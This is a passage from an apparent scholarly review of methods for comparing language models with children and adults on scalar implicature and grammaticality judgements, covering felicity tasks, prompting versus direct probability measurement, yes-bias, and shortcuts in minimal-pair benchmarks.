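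The child's explanation is the hardest part to replace, because it shows which reading led to the answer. Researchers also use it to decide which children's answers to include. Lidz and Musolino excluded six Kannada-speaking children who either gave the same answer every time or couldn't explain their answers. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to models. A model can write an explanation on request, but the explanation may be plausible without being the reason for the answer. Gualmini and colleagues used a simpler check that would also suit models. When children agreed that the troll hadn't delivered two pizzas, the researchers asked "Which ones?", and the children pointed to the pizzas on the road.

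## Felicity judgements: true, but would anyone say it?

Suppose a child has eaten every cookie on the plate and tells a parent, "Some of the cookies were eaten." The sentence is true, because if all the cookies were eaten, then some were. But the parent will probably infer that some cookies are left. This inference is a scalar implicature. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying, and this kind depends on a scale of words from weaker to stronger, such as "some", "many", "most" and "all".

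The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect one another to be as informative as the occasion requires. A cooperative speaker who knew that all the cookies were gone would have said "all", so a listener who hears "some" concludes that not all are gone. The same reasoning works without a fixed scale of words like "some" and "all". If someone asks Jane whether she danced with John and Bill and she replies "I danced with John", the listener infers that she didn't dance with Bill.

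A speaker can take back an implicature, which linguists call cancelling it. "Some of the cookies were eaten. In fact, all of them were" makes sense, but replacing "all" with "none" makes it a contradiction.

A truth-value judgement task handles such sentences badly because it offers only two answers. If a child watches a puppet eat all the cookies and accepts its claim that it ate "some", the child may have missed the implication "not all", or may have noticed that the puppet said too little but decided this wasn't bad enough to call wrong.

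### Three strawberries

*Pragmatic tolerance* (Katsos and Bishop, 2011) separated these two possibilities by adding a third answer. Children and adults watched animations and helped a character called Mr. Caveman learn English. In one story, a mouse carried off all five carrots, one at a time, and Mr. Caveman said that it had picked up some of the carrots. In another, a dog painted a triangle and a heart, and he mentioned only the triangle. Some of his other statements were false, and some were both true and informative.

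In the first experiment, 20 children aged five and six said whether each answer was right or wrong. They were over 95% correct on the false answers and the informative ones. But they rejected only 26% of the underinformative answers with "some" and 31% of those like the one about the triangle. The 20 adults objected to all the underinformative answers, but about 12% of their objections to the "some" answers and 33% of their objections to the other kind were indirect, such as "yes, but he also painted the heart". No adult responded to a false answer this way.

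In the second experiment, 18 other children of about the same age rewarded Mr. Caveman with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. These are their rewards for answers with "some" or "all":

| Mr. Caveman's answer | Small | Big | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| True but underinformative | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| False | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Sixteen of the 18 children consistently gave underinformative answers the middle reward, as all ten adults did. The children never gave the middle strawberry for the other two kinds of answer in the table, so they can't just have liked it. Katsos and Bishop call this pragmatic tolerance, meaning that children notice when a speaker says too little but treat it as a smaller fault than saying something false.

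The two experiments tested different children, so they don't directly show that a child who says "right" would also choose the middle strawberry. Schaeken reports an experiment in which the same children answered in both formats. They too chose the middle of the scale more often for underinformative sentences.

Another weakness is that the second experiment changed both the question and the number of answers. "Is that right?" prompts participants to judge whether the statement is true, while choosing a reward prompts them to judge how well Mr. Caveman spoke. Repeating the reward task with only two strawberries to choose from would show how much of the effect comes from the third option.

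Other evidence suggests that children notice more than their yes-or-no answers show. In a 1985 study that Katsos and Bishop describe, six-year-olds heard instructions that didn't make clear which of three toy figures to choose. They could point to a "mystery man" if they weren't sure, and did so 68% of the time. But when asked whether the experimenter had told them enough, they said yes 80% of the time.

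### Noticing too little and inferring "not all"

A child who objects to "some of the carrots" has noticed that Mr. Caveman could have said more. Katsos and Bishop argue that the objection doesn't show that the child inferred "not all". Foppolo, Guasti and Chierchia (2012) disagree in *Scalar Implicatures in Child Language*. They think that recognising that a speaker could have made a more informative statement is the same thing as generating the implicature.

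Whichever side is right, a benchmark needs to test two situations. In the first, the listener saw the mouse take every carrot and can judge whether the speaker chose good words. In the second, the listener saw nothing and has to work out what happened from the words. Success in the first doesn't guarantee success in the second.

Katsos and Bishop's third experiment comes closer to the second situation. Fifteen five- and six-year-olds saw four possible endings and chose the one that matched "In my story, the mouse picked up some of the carrots". They chose the picture with three of the five carrots 83% of the time, and the one with all five only 7% of the time. They did about as well with "all" (86%). But they could have succeeded just by noticing that "some" poorly described the other carrot picture.

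To test the inference itself, Katsos and Bishop recommend having participants change a scene until it fits the sentence. Participants then don't have to judge a sentence that describes a finished scene poorly. Nausicaa Pouscoulous and colleagues used an action task of this kind in a 2007 study cited by Foppolo and colleagues. Only 32% of four-year-olds took "some" to be compatible with "all" in that task, compared with 91% in a task that asked whether statements were true.

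### How the task changes the result

Foppolo and colleagues told stories to Italian children and asked them whether a puppet had described the stories "well or badly". In one story, five Smurfs could travel by boat or by car, all five chose the boat, and the puppet said that some Smurfs had gone on a boat. Four-year-olds rejected such sentences 43% of the time, five-year-olds 42%, six-year-olds 83%, seven-year-olds 84% and adults 87%.

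Children seem to learn something important between five and six. But when the researchers varied the task, the results for five-year-olds ranged from below 40% to above 95%:

| Task | Five-year-olds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Story, then "some" | 12 | 42% rejected |
| Story, then "some of the" | 24 | 37.5% rejected |
| A correct sentence with "all" about other characters, then "some" | 12 | 42% rejected |
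| A correct and an incorrect sentence with "all", then "some of the" | 40 | 72.5% rejected |
| Choice between a puppet that says "some" and one that says "all" | 17 | Over 95% chose correctly |

The 17 children in the last row had all failed to reject "some" in a story task. They clearly knew that "all the chipmunks" described five chipmunks in the shower better than "some chipmunks" did, but in the story task they would have had to think of "all" themselves.

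The 72.5% is harder to explain. Hearing "all" used correctly had made no difference in the earlier experiment. This time, the children also heard the puppet say "all" when a dwarf had picked only three of five carrots. Foppolo and colleagues suggest that the contrast alerted the children to the two ways of understanding "some", just as five-year-olds can see both animals in the duck-rabbit picture once somebody tells them that both are there. The researchers admit this is speculation, and the new experiment also included other words that form scales.

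Poor general knowledge of conversation doesn't explain the failures. The 24 children in the second row also took a test in which they pointed to the doll that said something silly or rude. For example, when asked "What did you have for lunch?", one doll said "Some food" and another said "A pizza". The children averaged 22 out of 25, and their scores didn't predict which of them would reject "some" in the stories.

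Context makes a large difference even to older children. Ira Noveck reported in 2001 that only 11% of French seven-year-olds rejected statements such as "Some elephants have trunks" when they heard them without a story. *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures*, by Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues, reports a similar result with an Italian translation. But when the researchers gave Italian seven-year-olds a story task, almost all rejected the underinformative sentences.

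The response format can therefore create an apparent deficit or remove one. On a yes-or-no question, a child who notices the problem but tolerates it looks the same as one who noticed nothing. A choice between "some" and "all" removes the apparent deficit by supplying the word the child failed to think of. A benchmark that gave children one format and machines the other could make either group look better.

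### Filling the empty cell

In Dupoux's table of tasks, the entry for testing felicity in machines was just a question mark. Researchers have since tried comparing the probabilities of two continuations, prompting a model to say whether an interpretation follows, and comparing a model's probabilities with people's ratings. Most of these tests are about what a listener would infer, but Dupoux asked whether people would say a given sentence to convey a given meaning, which is closer to rewarding Mr. Caveman.

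The first results were hard to interpret. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, compared BERT's and GPT-2's representations of 198 sentences, such as "Some information should be secret", with their representations of two paraphrases of each. The original sentence was closer to the "not all" paraphrase ("Not all information should be secret") than to the "possibly all" paraphrase ("Possibly all information should be secret") in 170 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2. But the two paraphrases use different words, which could affect the similarity even if the models make no inference.

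*Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) tested models including GPT-4 on scalar adjectives. The models did well at identifying which adjectives belong to the same scale and which are stronger, but much less well at predicting when people draw the implicature that the stronger adjective does not apply.

### "Good" but "not excellent"

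People draw scalar implicatures much more readily from some pairs of words than from others, a pattern known as scalar diversity. "It is likely to rain" tends to suggest that rain isn't certain, but "The movie is good" doesn't usually suggest that the movie isn't excellent.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, May 2026) tested this with 60 word pairs from an earlier study of people and 100 sentences for each pair, which GPT-4o helped to write. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, all small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters.

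Each item starts with a sentence such as "The movie is good". One method compares the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations. The other methods ask the model whether it can conclude one of these sentences from the first, or which of the two it can conclude. Cho counts the model as accurate if it favors "not excellent".

Prompting gave higher accuracy than comparing continuations in nearly every condition. The two methods' results on individual items were also only weakly correlated (−0.15 to 0.27). However, the "not excellent" continuation has an extra word, which tends to lower its probability, and Cho describes no correction for length.

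The near-perfect scores of some Qwen2 models are even less reliable. When the models had to choose between two sentences, the implicature was always option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would score 100%. In eight of the nine combinations of Qwen2 model and prompt, accuracy hardly varied across word pairs, as would be expected if the model were favouring option 1 regardless of the words.

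Accuracy is also the wrong goal when people draw the inference only some of the time. These invented figures show how often people and two models infer "not" the stronger word:

| Word pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| some / all | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| warm / hot | 40% | 100% | 45% |
| good / excellent | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Average, scored as accuracy | 50% | 100% | 52% |

Model A gets full marks but misses the differences between the pairs. Model B behaves almost exactly like people and scores 52%.

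Cho did measure variation, in how steeply accuracy fell from the word pairs that most encourage the inference to those that least encourage it. Some models showed a clear decline, including the two larger Flan-T5 models with prompts. But Cho collected no new human answers and doesn't report how often people draw each inference, so we can't tell how closely the models' rates match people's.

### Taking an implicature back

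*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models recognise an implicature and then revise it when the speaker cancels it. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker plays golf near home, but if the speaker adds "Unfortunately the house is taking up time", this becomes less likely.

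The 271 items include 46 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone conversations, 31 passages from newspaper articles, 144 short dialogues from earlier tests and 50 exchanges from real telephone conversations. Linguists checked the items, and five English speakers rated how likely each interpretation was on a seven-point scale, with or without the cancelling remark. The models received the same material and chose "True" or "False" for the interpretation, with the order of the options varied.

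A model recognises an implicature if it gives "True" a higher probability than "False". The table shows how often people and some of the models did so:

| | "Some" | Newspaper | Short dialogues | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 82.6% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | 93.5% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 93.5% | 90.3% | 77.1% | 42.0% |
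| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 87.1% | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, interpretation only | 100% | 77.4% | 100% | 92.0% |

The large models did worst on real conversations. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models still understand what speakers leave unsaid less well than people do. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so the strongest current models may do better.

The last row points to a problem with the test. The researchers also gave models the interpretations without the conversations they came from. Gemma 3 4B then chose "True" for 92% of the items based on real conversations, compared with 70% when it could read the conversations. "True" is the right answer to every recognition item, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will score well. Adding interpretations that don't follow from the conversation would expose this tendency.

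The standard for models is also stricter than the one for people. A model has to favour "True" outright, whereas the researchers converted each person's ratings to *z*-scores and counted people as recognising an implicature if their average rating was then above zero. Suppose someone gives every ordinary item a 4, the middle of the scale, and every cancelled item a 1. Those 4s count as recognition because they are above the person's average, even though the person was undecided.

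The cancellation test partly corrects for a habit of saying "True", because a model passes only if its probability of "True" falls after the cancelling remark. But the test can wrongly fail a model that said "False" from the start. The researchers estimated the GPT models' probabilities from ten answers per item. If none of the ten was "True", the estimate could not fall, and the model failed the item even if it understood the remark.

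It is therefore more informative to look only at the implicatures that a model recognised in the first place. For the 50 real conversations, the published percentages work out as follows:

| | Recognised | Also revised after the remark | Share revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 | 92% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 21 | 20 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 18 | 60% |

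Qwen's difficulty was almost entirely with recognising the implicature, while Llama also often failed to revise it. The numbers are small, and any fall in probability, however slight, counts as a revision.

### Giving a model three strawberries

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, gives a model the choice that Katsos and Bishop gave children. Such a study would be easy to run. The experimenter could describe the mouse taking each carrot in turn, as in the original, so that the story never contains the word "all". The model would then choose a small, big or huge strawberry for Mr. Caveman's answer, with the order of the options varied.

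A model that checked only whether the answer was true would give him the huge strawberry. One that treated "not all" as part of the meaning of "some" would give him the small one. If a model rewarded false and fully informative answers as people do, it should choose the middle strawberry only if it treated the answer as true but inadequate. The same model could answer the yes-or-no version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the first, so researchers could measure the effect of the format without the practice effects that complicate testing a child twice.

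### When people disagree about the answer

All ten adults in the strawberry experiment gave every underinformative answer the middle reward, so this task could reasonably have an answer key. Adults disagree more when they have to say "right" or "wrong", partly because neither answer expresses what they think, so better options can remove some of the disagreement.

Some disagreement between listeners can't be removed. Whether "warm" suggests "not hot" depends on the listener and the situation, and a listener who doesn't draw the inference hasn't made a mistake. For items like this, a benchmark should record how many people gave each answer and compare that distribution with the model's. Using the majority answer as the key would treat a 55 to 45 split the same as a 99 to 1 split.

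The benchmark should also record which answers came from the same person. In Katsos and Bishop's yes-or-no experiment, children rejected 26% of the underinformative sentences with "some" overall, but 13 of the 20 children rejected at most one of the six sentences, four rejected at least five, and only three were in between. A model that rejected each sentence with a probability of 26% would match the group average without resembling most of the children.

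Researchers therefore have to decide whether a model stands for one speaker or a population. If it stands for one speaker, it should answer similar items about as consistently as a person does. If it stands for a population, its probabilities should match the proportions of people who give each answer.

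## Putting the question to a machine: probabilities or answers

To compare a model's probabilities with people's answers, researchers must choose whether to measure the probability of the test sentence itself or the probability of each reply to a question about it. A model can pass a test under one method and fail it under the other.

### One pair of sentences, two methods

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the methods on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the direct measurement, they gave the model each sentence alone and compared the two string probabilities. The model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable, as it would be with log probabilities of −18 for "has" and −21 for "have". This test uses no instructions and doesn't require the model to interpret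 the word "grammatical".

The other method, prompting, is to ask the model the question in words. In one prompt, Hu and Levy presented a single sentence and asked for a yes or no answer to "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" In another, they presented both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. They then compared the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" or "1", rather than the probabilities of the sentences themselves.

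These invented figures show what a model might do:

| What the prompt contains | Probability of each answer |
|---|---|
| "Every child has studied" | Yes 0.95, No 0.05 |
| "Every child have studied" | Yes 0.80, No 0.20 |
| Both sentences, with "has" as sentence 1 | "1" 0.90, "2" 0.10 |
| Both sentences, with "has" as sentence 2 | "1" 0.70, "2" 0.30 |

The model's likeliest answers are "Yes" to both sentences and "1" in both orders, so it is right half the time on each test. But "Yes" is more probable for the grammatical sentence, and "1" is more probable when sentence 1 is the grammatical one. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, average over the two orders to bring out this difference:

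$$\Delta=\frac12\left[\log\frac{P(1\mid\text{good first})}{P(2\mid\text{good first})}+\log\frac{P(2\mid\text{good second})}{P(1\mid\text{good second})}\right]$$

Here the two terms are 2.20 and −0.85. Their average is about 0.7, which is above zero, so the model passes. A general preference for "1" raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average. But the model would probably answer "1" both times if asked.

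### What prompting hid in earlier models

Hu and Levy tested six models on 735 pairs of sentences. The most advanced models were versions of GPT-3.5. Direct probabilities generally gave the highest accuracy. Prompts containing both sentences worked better than prompts containing one, at least for models that scored above chance.

The scoring put the single-sentence prompts at a disadvantage because a model had to favor "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the bad one, whereas the direct method only required it to rank the good sentence higher. The prompts with both sentences allow a fairer comparison, and direct probabilities generally did better there too. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

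*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) explained the gap using the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. These are challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, for example, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds task demands. Infants aged six to nine months can look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name.

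To answer a prompt, a language model must interpret the question and connect each sentence with its number, among other things. Hu and Frank expected these demands to hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the methods shrank as models got larger, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker for grammar than for predicting words. Two families of models stayed close to chance on the grammar prompts at every size.

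They also tested one model at ten points during training. Its direct scores for predicting words leveled off early, while its prompted scores kept rising. A researcher who used only prompts could therefore conclude that a model learned something later than it did.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, while larger ones did better with prompts.

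The two methods still disagreed about which pairs were hard. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each method were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs, but kappa would be 0.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. They found no closer match. A model may therefore draw on different knowledge when it answers questions about sentences than when it predicts words.

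Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggests that the two methods are loosely like testing comprehension and production. The sentences in each of his 282 pairs differ only in which word is stressed. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for instance, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

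Direct probabilities were above chance for every model and beat prompts for the small ones. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, prompts with both sentences did far better than direct probabilities, reaching up to 95.3% accuracy. Pasternak attributes this to these models rarely producing bold or capitals unless asked, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison less reliable. He tested this by marking stress with random strings of symbols, which are even less likely. As he had predicted, accuracy fell more for direct probabilities than for prompts with both sentences.

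Smaller models still have trouble with prompts. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) is a new version of BLiMP that controls word frequency. On pairs made of common words, the smallest Gemma 4 model tested scored 78.3% with direct probabilities, but only 56.4% with a method that prompted it about each sentence and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 sentence pairs, asking about each pair in both orders. On more than 95% of the pairs, ten models chose the same letter both times, and therefore a different sentence. Size mattered less than instruction tuning (extra training in following requests). One model with 12 billion parameters answered by position, while an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion chose the same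 sentence in both orders about two-thirds of the time.

Babarytskyi and colleagues averaged each model's prompted score over both orders of the sentences, which largely removes a constant preference for one letter. Their argument that the score of a model that answers by position measures only the strength of that habit would be true if they had used one order. The averaging may explain how one model had the third-highest prompted score although it chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than one pair in five. The averaged score can reveal weak knowledge, and the consistency figure shows whether the model's actual answers are usable.

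These are the average scores of all 19 models:

| What the pair tests | Direct probability | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb | 95.1% | 83.8% |
| Adjective and noun | 86.9% | 78.5% |
| Numeral and noun | 84.5% | 75.6% |
| Case required by the verb | 76.8% | 64.8% |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 77.3% | 68.1% |
| Form used to address someone | 15.3% | 32.5% |

The last row shows that direct probabilities can mislead too. In standard Ukrainian, a name changes form when the speaker addresses the person, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe", but most of the models assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the unchanged name. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the average only to 32.3%. A model with extra training on Ukrainian scored 95.0% after the same correction, so the scoring method can't be the main cause. The other models had probably seen too little standard Ukrainian, or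 too much text that doesn't follow the rule.

### Three models that said yes too often

In their 2023 study, Dentella and colleagues prompted two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT to say whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half were ungrammatical. They asked the models about each sentence ten times. Eighty people answered the same question, also ten times per sentence, though each person saw only one construction.

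The last two columns follow from the first two, since half of the sentences were grammatical:

| Model | Correct | Answered yes | Yes to grammatical | Yes to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. People did far better and became more accurate as the sentences were repeated. The models generally did not improve with repetition.

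The models also contradicted themselves. On average, 1.84 of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more common answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because chatbots normally pick at random among the likely next tokens. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 will answer "No" about twice in ten tries, even though its probabilities haven't changed. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) points out that how much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

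But randomness doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's more common answer to a sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%, and the models still failed on ungrammatical sentences.

### How much can a bias towards yes explain?

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a judge can tell good sentences from bad ones, from the criterion, which is how readily the judge says yes. A percentage of correct answers mixes the two together. Laubrock (2026) applies the theory to language models in *Represented but misread*.

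Suppose a judge says yes to 90% of good sentences and 60% of bad ones. The judge is right about 90% of the good sentences and 40% of the bad ones, which averages 65%. The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(0.90) - z(0.60) = 1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below that point. A judge with the opposite bias, who says yes to 40% of good sentences and 10% of bad ones, has the same accuracy and the same *d′*.

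In a forced choice between a good and a bad sentence, the predicted accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(0.73)\approx 0.77$$

where Φ reverses *z* and gives the proportion of the curve below a value. The judge would therefore score about 77% in forced choice, compared with 65% on yes-or-no questions, without knowing any more about the language.

Removing the bias explains only part of this increase. A judge with the same *d′* and no bias would say yes to about 70% of good sentences and 30% of bad ones, for a score of 70%. The other seven points come from having two sentences to compare.

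The calculation assumes that the judge forms an impression of how good each sentence is, and that these impressions are normally distributed with the same spread for good and bad sentences. It also assumes that the two impressions in a pair vary independently, which produces the √2, and that the judge picks the sentence that seems better, regardless of its position.

Minimal pairs break the assumption of independence, because anything the two sentences share, such as a rare word, affects both impressions. If the correlation between the two impressions is *r*, the formula becomes

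$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}\right)$$

With *r* at 0.5, the same judge would score about 85%.

Dentella and colleagues calculated an average *d′* of 0.63 for their three models. Under the basic formula, this corresponds to about 67% in forced choice, ten points above the 57% the models scored. The models were biased towards yes, but this can't have hidden near-perfect judgement unless matching the sentences also made a large difference.

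The direction of the bias varies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models with the same choices labelled either A and B or yes and no. In English, the yes-or-no version increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that such biases are still widespread in ten leading models, though they take different forms. Its questions were about moral dilemmas, so the size of the bias may differ for grammar.

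### The reply and the demand for equal treatment

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical point under test, then compared the probabilities of the two strings. The two GPT-3 models scored at or near 100% on every construction except deeply nested sentences, on which people were also below chance (47.1%). People were more likely to accept a sentence the less surprising it was relative to its partner, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

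They also objected that people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely and the researchers classified their replies. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. The two GPT-3 models were still close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argued in *Reply to Hu et al* that this holds models to a different standard from people, who had judged single sentences. Even the best single cut-off in string probability classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, about the same accuracy as prompting.

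They also found that Hu and colleagues had accepted some odd replies. One model wrote "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" and got credit because the reply ended in "C", the key for "correct". The sentences were also online before the newer models were tested, so those models may have seen them.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) supports the critics with an analogy. If dishes differ only in how much salt they contain, a look of disgust will track how salty they are. But a look of disgust alone doesn't show that a dish has too much salt, since too much oregano could cause it too. This is a good argument against judging a single sentence's grammar by its probability, but a weaker one against using minimal pairs.

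The GPT-3 models were poor at judging sentences when asked, which is what Dentella and colleagues had tested. But the results for pairs show that the models were sensitive to most of the constructions, so their bad answers don't show that they lacked the grammar. GPT-4's results make it unsafe to assume that newer models are also poor at judging sentences.

Treating people and models equally also takes more than giving them the same wording. Goldberg and colleagues gave people short puzzles from a later study by Dentella's group, about who kissed or avoided whom. People scored 85.2% when they could reread the statement while answering, but 73.0% when they couldn't. A model can use the whole prompt while answering, so the first condition looks more equal, but the second is closer to ordinary listening.

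The wording of the question also affects the answer. Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate "Rats rats rat rat rats", which has the same structure as the sentence about dogs, on a seven-point scale. It gave a 2 when it received the same instructions as people had, and a 7 when asked how a professional linguist would rate the sentence. Asking whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" may lead a model to answer as a linguist would, so a benchmark that compares models with ordinary speakers should ask how natural the sentence sounds.

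The fairest comparison is to give people and models the same format, either single sentences or pairs, and to report direct probabilities as a separate measurement of the model.

### Fitting the test without giving away the answer

Researchers who test infants also need a response that the infant can make and a procedure that doesn't give away the right answer. If the matching picture is on the left in half of the trials, an infant who always looks left scores 50%. A model that always answers "1" also scores 50% if the order of the sentences is swapped in half of the trials. In one test, Cho always put the implicature first, so the test lacked this safeguard.

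Practice is riskier because it can teach what is being tested, as the rewards in the head-turn procedure may do. Laubrock studied models that judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's training did more than teach it how to take the test. Its judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries improved, but its judgements of chat messages reversed.

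A safer approach is to have the model practise the answer format on an unrelated task, such as choosing the longer of two words. A model that fails this practice can't use the format, so its grammar score would mean little.

### Which models reveal their probabilities

Direct measurement requires the probability of every word in a sentence the researcher supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open model, but the company behind a commercial model decides what to reveal. OpenAI removed access to them for one version of GPT-3.5 two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Hu and colleagues had only prompted answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that most commercial models didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

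The 2026 studies of grammar and stress all used open models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Researchers who tested commercial models that year, such as Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues and Higuchi and colleagues, used those models' answers. Higuchi's comparison table therefore combines direct probabilities for some systems with prompted choices for others, and some of the differences between systems may come from the testing method.

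Some services may reveal the probabilities of the words a model writes but not of the words in the prompt. Researchers can then compare "Yes" with "No" as answers, but not the probabilities of two sentences they supply. They can also roughly estimate each answer's probability by asking the same question many times. This won't work for whole sentences, because a sentence with a log probability of −18 would come up only about once in 66 million attempts.

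## Checking the items: shortcuts, wrong labels and human agreement

A benchmark score is only as good as the test items, however researchers get answers from the model. Even a well-matched pair of sentences can fail as a test, because the model may pick the right sentence without knowing the rule, or speakers may not prefer the sentence labeled correct.

### Right answers without grammar

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argue that BLiMP and Zorro, whose sentences come from templates, allow too many shortcuts. A thousand pairs from one template have essentially the same structure. BLiMP has six templates for subject-verb agreement. In four of them the verb comes right after its subject, so a model only needs to know which words often occur together. The other two put a second noun in between,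 as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore pass all six by matching the verb to the first noun, a rule that fails on "Behind the ovens, the sister bakes".

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object to sentences with odd meanings, such as Zorro's "the lie on the foot is flat". Both sentences in a pair are equally odd, but the researchers argue that the oddity may still interact with the grammar, and they cite evidence that implausible meanings can affect people's forced choices.

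Two five-gram models, which predict each item from the previous four, were trained on about five million words of speech to children to see how far a learner could get without grammar. One used words and the other used parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb". On Zorro, the word model scored 63.4% and the part-of-speech model 57.6%, compared with 78.9% for BabyBERTa, a small neural network trained on the same speech. At least one of the simple models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 templates and on about a third of BLiMP's.

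The researchers then wrote a simple rule for each template, without any reference to sentence structure. These rules scored 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, where GPT-2 scored 81.5%. But the researchers had seen the right answers when they wrote the rules. One rule chooses the sentence whose third-last word is "the", and it is always right on its template. A model wouldn't learn to do that from ordinary text, and models don't train on the test's answers. The rules show how uniform the templates are, but the five-gram models are better evidence of what a model could learn, because they learned from the same text as BabyBERTa.

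Another of their results is weaker than it looks. The two five-gram models together score 83.4% on Zorro, ahead of BabyBERTa, when a pair counts as solved if either model gets it right. Under that rule, two random guesses per pair would score 75%, and two models with the same individual accuracies as these but unrelated errors would score about 84%.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend instead using the sentences from the two replication studies by Sprouse and colleagues, which together cover 519 sentence types with eight plausible sentences each. On 2,391 pairs made from these sentences, a model that used only three-word sequences did about as well as the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR. It was trained on 100 million words, far more than the version of BabyBERTa trained on speech to children. Still, the result shows that carefully written sentences also need to be tested against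 a simple baseline.

Comparing the eight sentences of each type tests whether a judgement depends on structure or on the particular words. People's ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations within a type, while the most consistent neural model's scores varied by 0.45. However, the three-word model's scores varied by only 0.33 when raw log probability was used, so consistency doesn't prove that a model has learned the structure.

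### What a five-word window can see

"Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" differ only in the last word, so a five-gram model's choice between them depends on that word. The model has probably never seen "Rachelle had bought that", so it falls back on shorter sequences. It picks the right sentence because "that chair" is common and "that chairs" is rare.

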